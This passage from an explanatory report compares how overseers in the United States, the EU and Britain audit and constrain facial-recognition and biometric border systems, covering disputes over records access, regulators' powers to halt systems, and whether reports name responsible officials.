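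The dispute over records may matter more in practice. DHS refused Cuffari access to some records until he justified his requests under a test with "six distinct variables". DHS OIG told Congress that this test had no basis in the Inspector General Act. Percival suggested that Cuffari wanted unlimited access to every DHS computer system, which Cuffari denied. Cuffari said that Percival had cited no Act of Congress that limited his access, and that Noem had not used her power to stop him. If he was right on both points, he had a much stronger legal case than DHS.

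Some Republicans were angry too. At a hearing in March, Senator Thom Tillis said a letter from the inspector general's office listed ten occasions when DHS leaders had misled investigators or prohibited inquiries. Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026) reported that he threatened to hold up the Senate's business until DHS answered his questions. The inspector general needs this kind of help from Congress because the office has no power to compel DHS.

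### A board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews federal counterterrorism programmes. It can see agencies' records and publishes its findings as far as classification allows, but it can't order changes. By law it has five members and needs three to take formal decisions. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams.

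The board's staff finished their long review of TSA's face matching anyway. PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025) came out that May as a staff report, without a board vote, and listed Williams as the only board member.

The staff praised some of TSA's safeguards but found that the opt-out was unclear and that there were no figures on how many impostors the machines had caught, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. They recommended that TSA expand the system only after establishing that the benefits outweigh the added risks to privacy and liberty. They also wanted independent public audits and, before deployment, vendor tests of accuracy across demographic groups. EPIC noted that TSA had not disclosed a schedule for its own compliance reviews or promised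 to share the results with overseers.

TSA says the checks are voluntary and that nobody is penalized for declining. A bill before the Senate would require a non-biometric alternative at every checkpoint and limit how long TSA keeps the data. It has sponsors from both parties but was still in committee in September 2026. TSA could change its policy in the meantime, and a board with one member could do little more than object.

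### Europe: the power to stop, and audits still to come

In the EU, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees eu-LISA, which runs the central EES database, while national data protection authorities oversee each country's border posts. EU law guarantees the independence of both. They can enter premises, demand records and, unlike any of the American overseers, forbid the use of personal data.

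Regulation 2017/2226 requires regulators to audit their parts of the Entry/Exit System (EES) at least every three years after it starts operating. The system began its phased launch in October 2025, so regulators could meet that duty without finishing an audit until late 2028, after officers have used the EES through three summers. National authorities must also publish each year how many travellers asked for corrections and what happened to those requests, which should give an early indication of how often the records are wrong.

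National authorities have shown that they will stop a face-matching system. In September 2025 the Italian regulator suspended one that let passengers at Milan's Linate airport board without showing documents. It objected that the system stored face templates centrally, outside passengers' control. The system was optional, so suspending it only meant that passengers had to show their documents again. A regulator would find it harder to stop the EES, because the law requires governments to use it, and would probably order changes to one country's equipment instead.

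The European Data Protection Supervisor's audits of eu-LISA go to the EU's institutions and national regulators, and the public may see little of them. Police and border guards use another eu-LISA database, the Schengen Information System, to look up wanted people and stolen documents. The Supervisor found thousands of security flaws in the system and rated them serious, and a contractor took years to fix some of them. These findings became public only in 2025, when Bloomberg and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports obtained leaked confidential documents.

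A regulator's order isn't necessarily final either. In January 2022 the Supervisor told Europol, the EU's police agency, to erase large quantities of data about people with no established link to crime. Within months, the Parliament and Council changed the law so that Europol could keep the data. Elected legislators are entitled to overrule a regulator, and in this case they had to do so openly.

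### Britain: three overseers with different gaps

Britain's Information Commissioner has powers similar to a European regulator's, and has used them against the Home Office. In March 2024 the commissioner's office issued an enforcement notice over a trial in which the department had fitted GPS tags to migrants without properly assessing how intrusive constant tracking was, or why it was necessary. The Home Office had already stopped tagging people under the trial, so the notice mainly affected the data it had kept and any future scheme.

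The Information Commissioner can compel a department to answer questions, but the commissioner's office also has to know what to ask about. In December 2025 the office complained that the Home Office, despite regular contact, had not told it about racial bias in the software police use to search stored photographs. Testers at the National Physical Laboratory had found the bias.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner is much weaker. The Home Secretary appoints the commissioner, whose main task with cameras is to encourage public bodies to follow a code of practice. The commissioner has no right to inspect camera systems and can't demand documents or impose penalties. The code binds police forces and councils in England and Wales, but not immigration officers. The commissioner could therefore criticise the Home Office's live facial recognition at Holyhead but had no formal way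 to correct it.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration inspects e-gates. The inspector's staff visit ports, watch officers at work and examine Home Office records. They send their reports to the Home Secretary, who publishes them but can remove passages to protect national security or someone's safety. The Home Office replies to each recommendation but doesn't have to accept it.

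David Neal, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that Border Force officers sometimes had to leave the e-gates they were supposed to be watching. He concluded that protection of the border was neither effective nor efficient. This undermines the usual assurance that an officer is there to step in at the e-gates.

The Home Office published Neal's findings on 29 February 2024, together with 12 other overdue reports. It had dismissed him nine days earlier for giving a newspaper information about checks on private flights, which it considered a breach of his terms of appointment. Neal had complained for months that the department was too slow to publish his work. Because the Home Secretary appoints the chief inspector, controls publication of the reports and can dismiss the inspector, the inspector's independence is mainly limited to deciding what to write.

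### Powers compared

| Overseer | Independence | Access | Publication | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Works for Congress | Legal right to agency records | Usually public | No |
| DHS inspector general | Inside DHS; the Secretary can block an audit | Legal right to DHS records, disputed in 2026 | Public unless classified | No |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Separate agency; the president removed most members | Legal right to agency records | Public as far as classification allows | No |
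| European Data Protection Supervisor | Guaranteed by EU law | eu-LISA's premises and records | Detailed audits often confidential | Yes |
| National data protection authorities in the EU | Guaranteed by EU law | National border posts and records | Varies by country | Yes |
| UK Information Commissioner | Separate regulator | Can demand information and carry out audits | Decides what to publish | Yes |
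| UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Appointed by the Home Secretary | Depends on cooperation | Annual report, through the Home Secretary | No |
| UK border inspector | Appointed and dismissed by the Home Secretary | Home Office sites, staff and records | By the Home Secretary, who can remove passages | No |

An overseer with the power to stop a system may not examine it. GAO can't stop a system, but its staff went to airports, read the signs and got CBP to change them. European regulators can halt face matching at a border post, but they have limited staff and many other organisations to supervise. Travellers would be best served by an overseer with GAO's persistence and an Italian regulator's powers.

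### Did anyone name the official responsible?

The overseers usually give the job title of the official who should fix a problem, but seldom say who caused it. GAO addressed all five of its recommendations to the Commissioner of CBP. After the theft of the travellers' pictures, the inspector general addressed one recommendation to CBP's Assistant Commissioner for Information and Technology and two to the deputy head of field operations. He held CBP "ultimately responsible" for securing the equipment, but blamed no individual official for leaving the port open. He identified the Perceptics employee who copied the pictures only as a member of staff.

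The oversight board's staff came closest to holding an office-holder responsible when they found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not reviewed TSA's system as required, though more than one person may have held the post while the review remained undone. In the dispute over the secret checkpoint audit, Cuffari went further in his letters, naming Noem as the official who chose the 13 readers. The public knows this because someone gave the letters to congressional staff and CBS News then obtained them.

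Auditors have a good reason to name job titles rather than people. A recommendation to the Assistant Commissioner still applies when a new one takes over, and employees would probably be less willing to talk to auditors who set out to blame individuals. But auditors could also record who approved the equipment and whether that person knew of the weakness. At Anzalduas, CBP and Unisys approved the maintenance requests, which went through CBP's help desk, so there were presumably records of who let Perceptics in.
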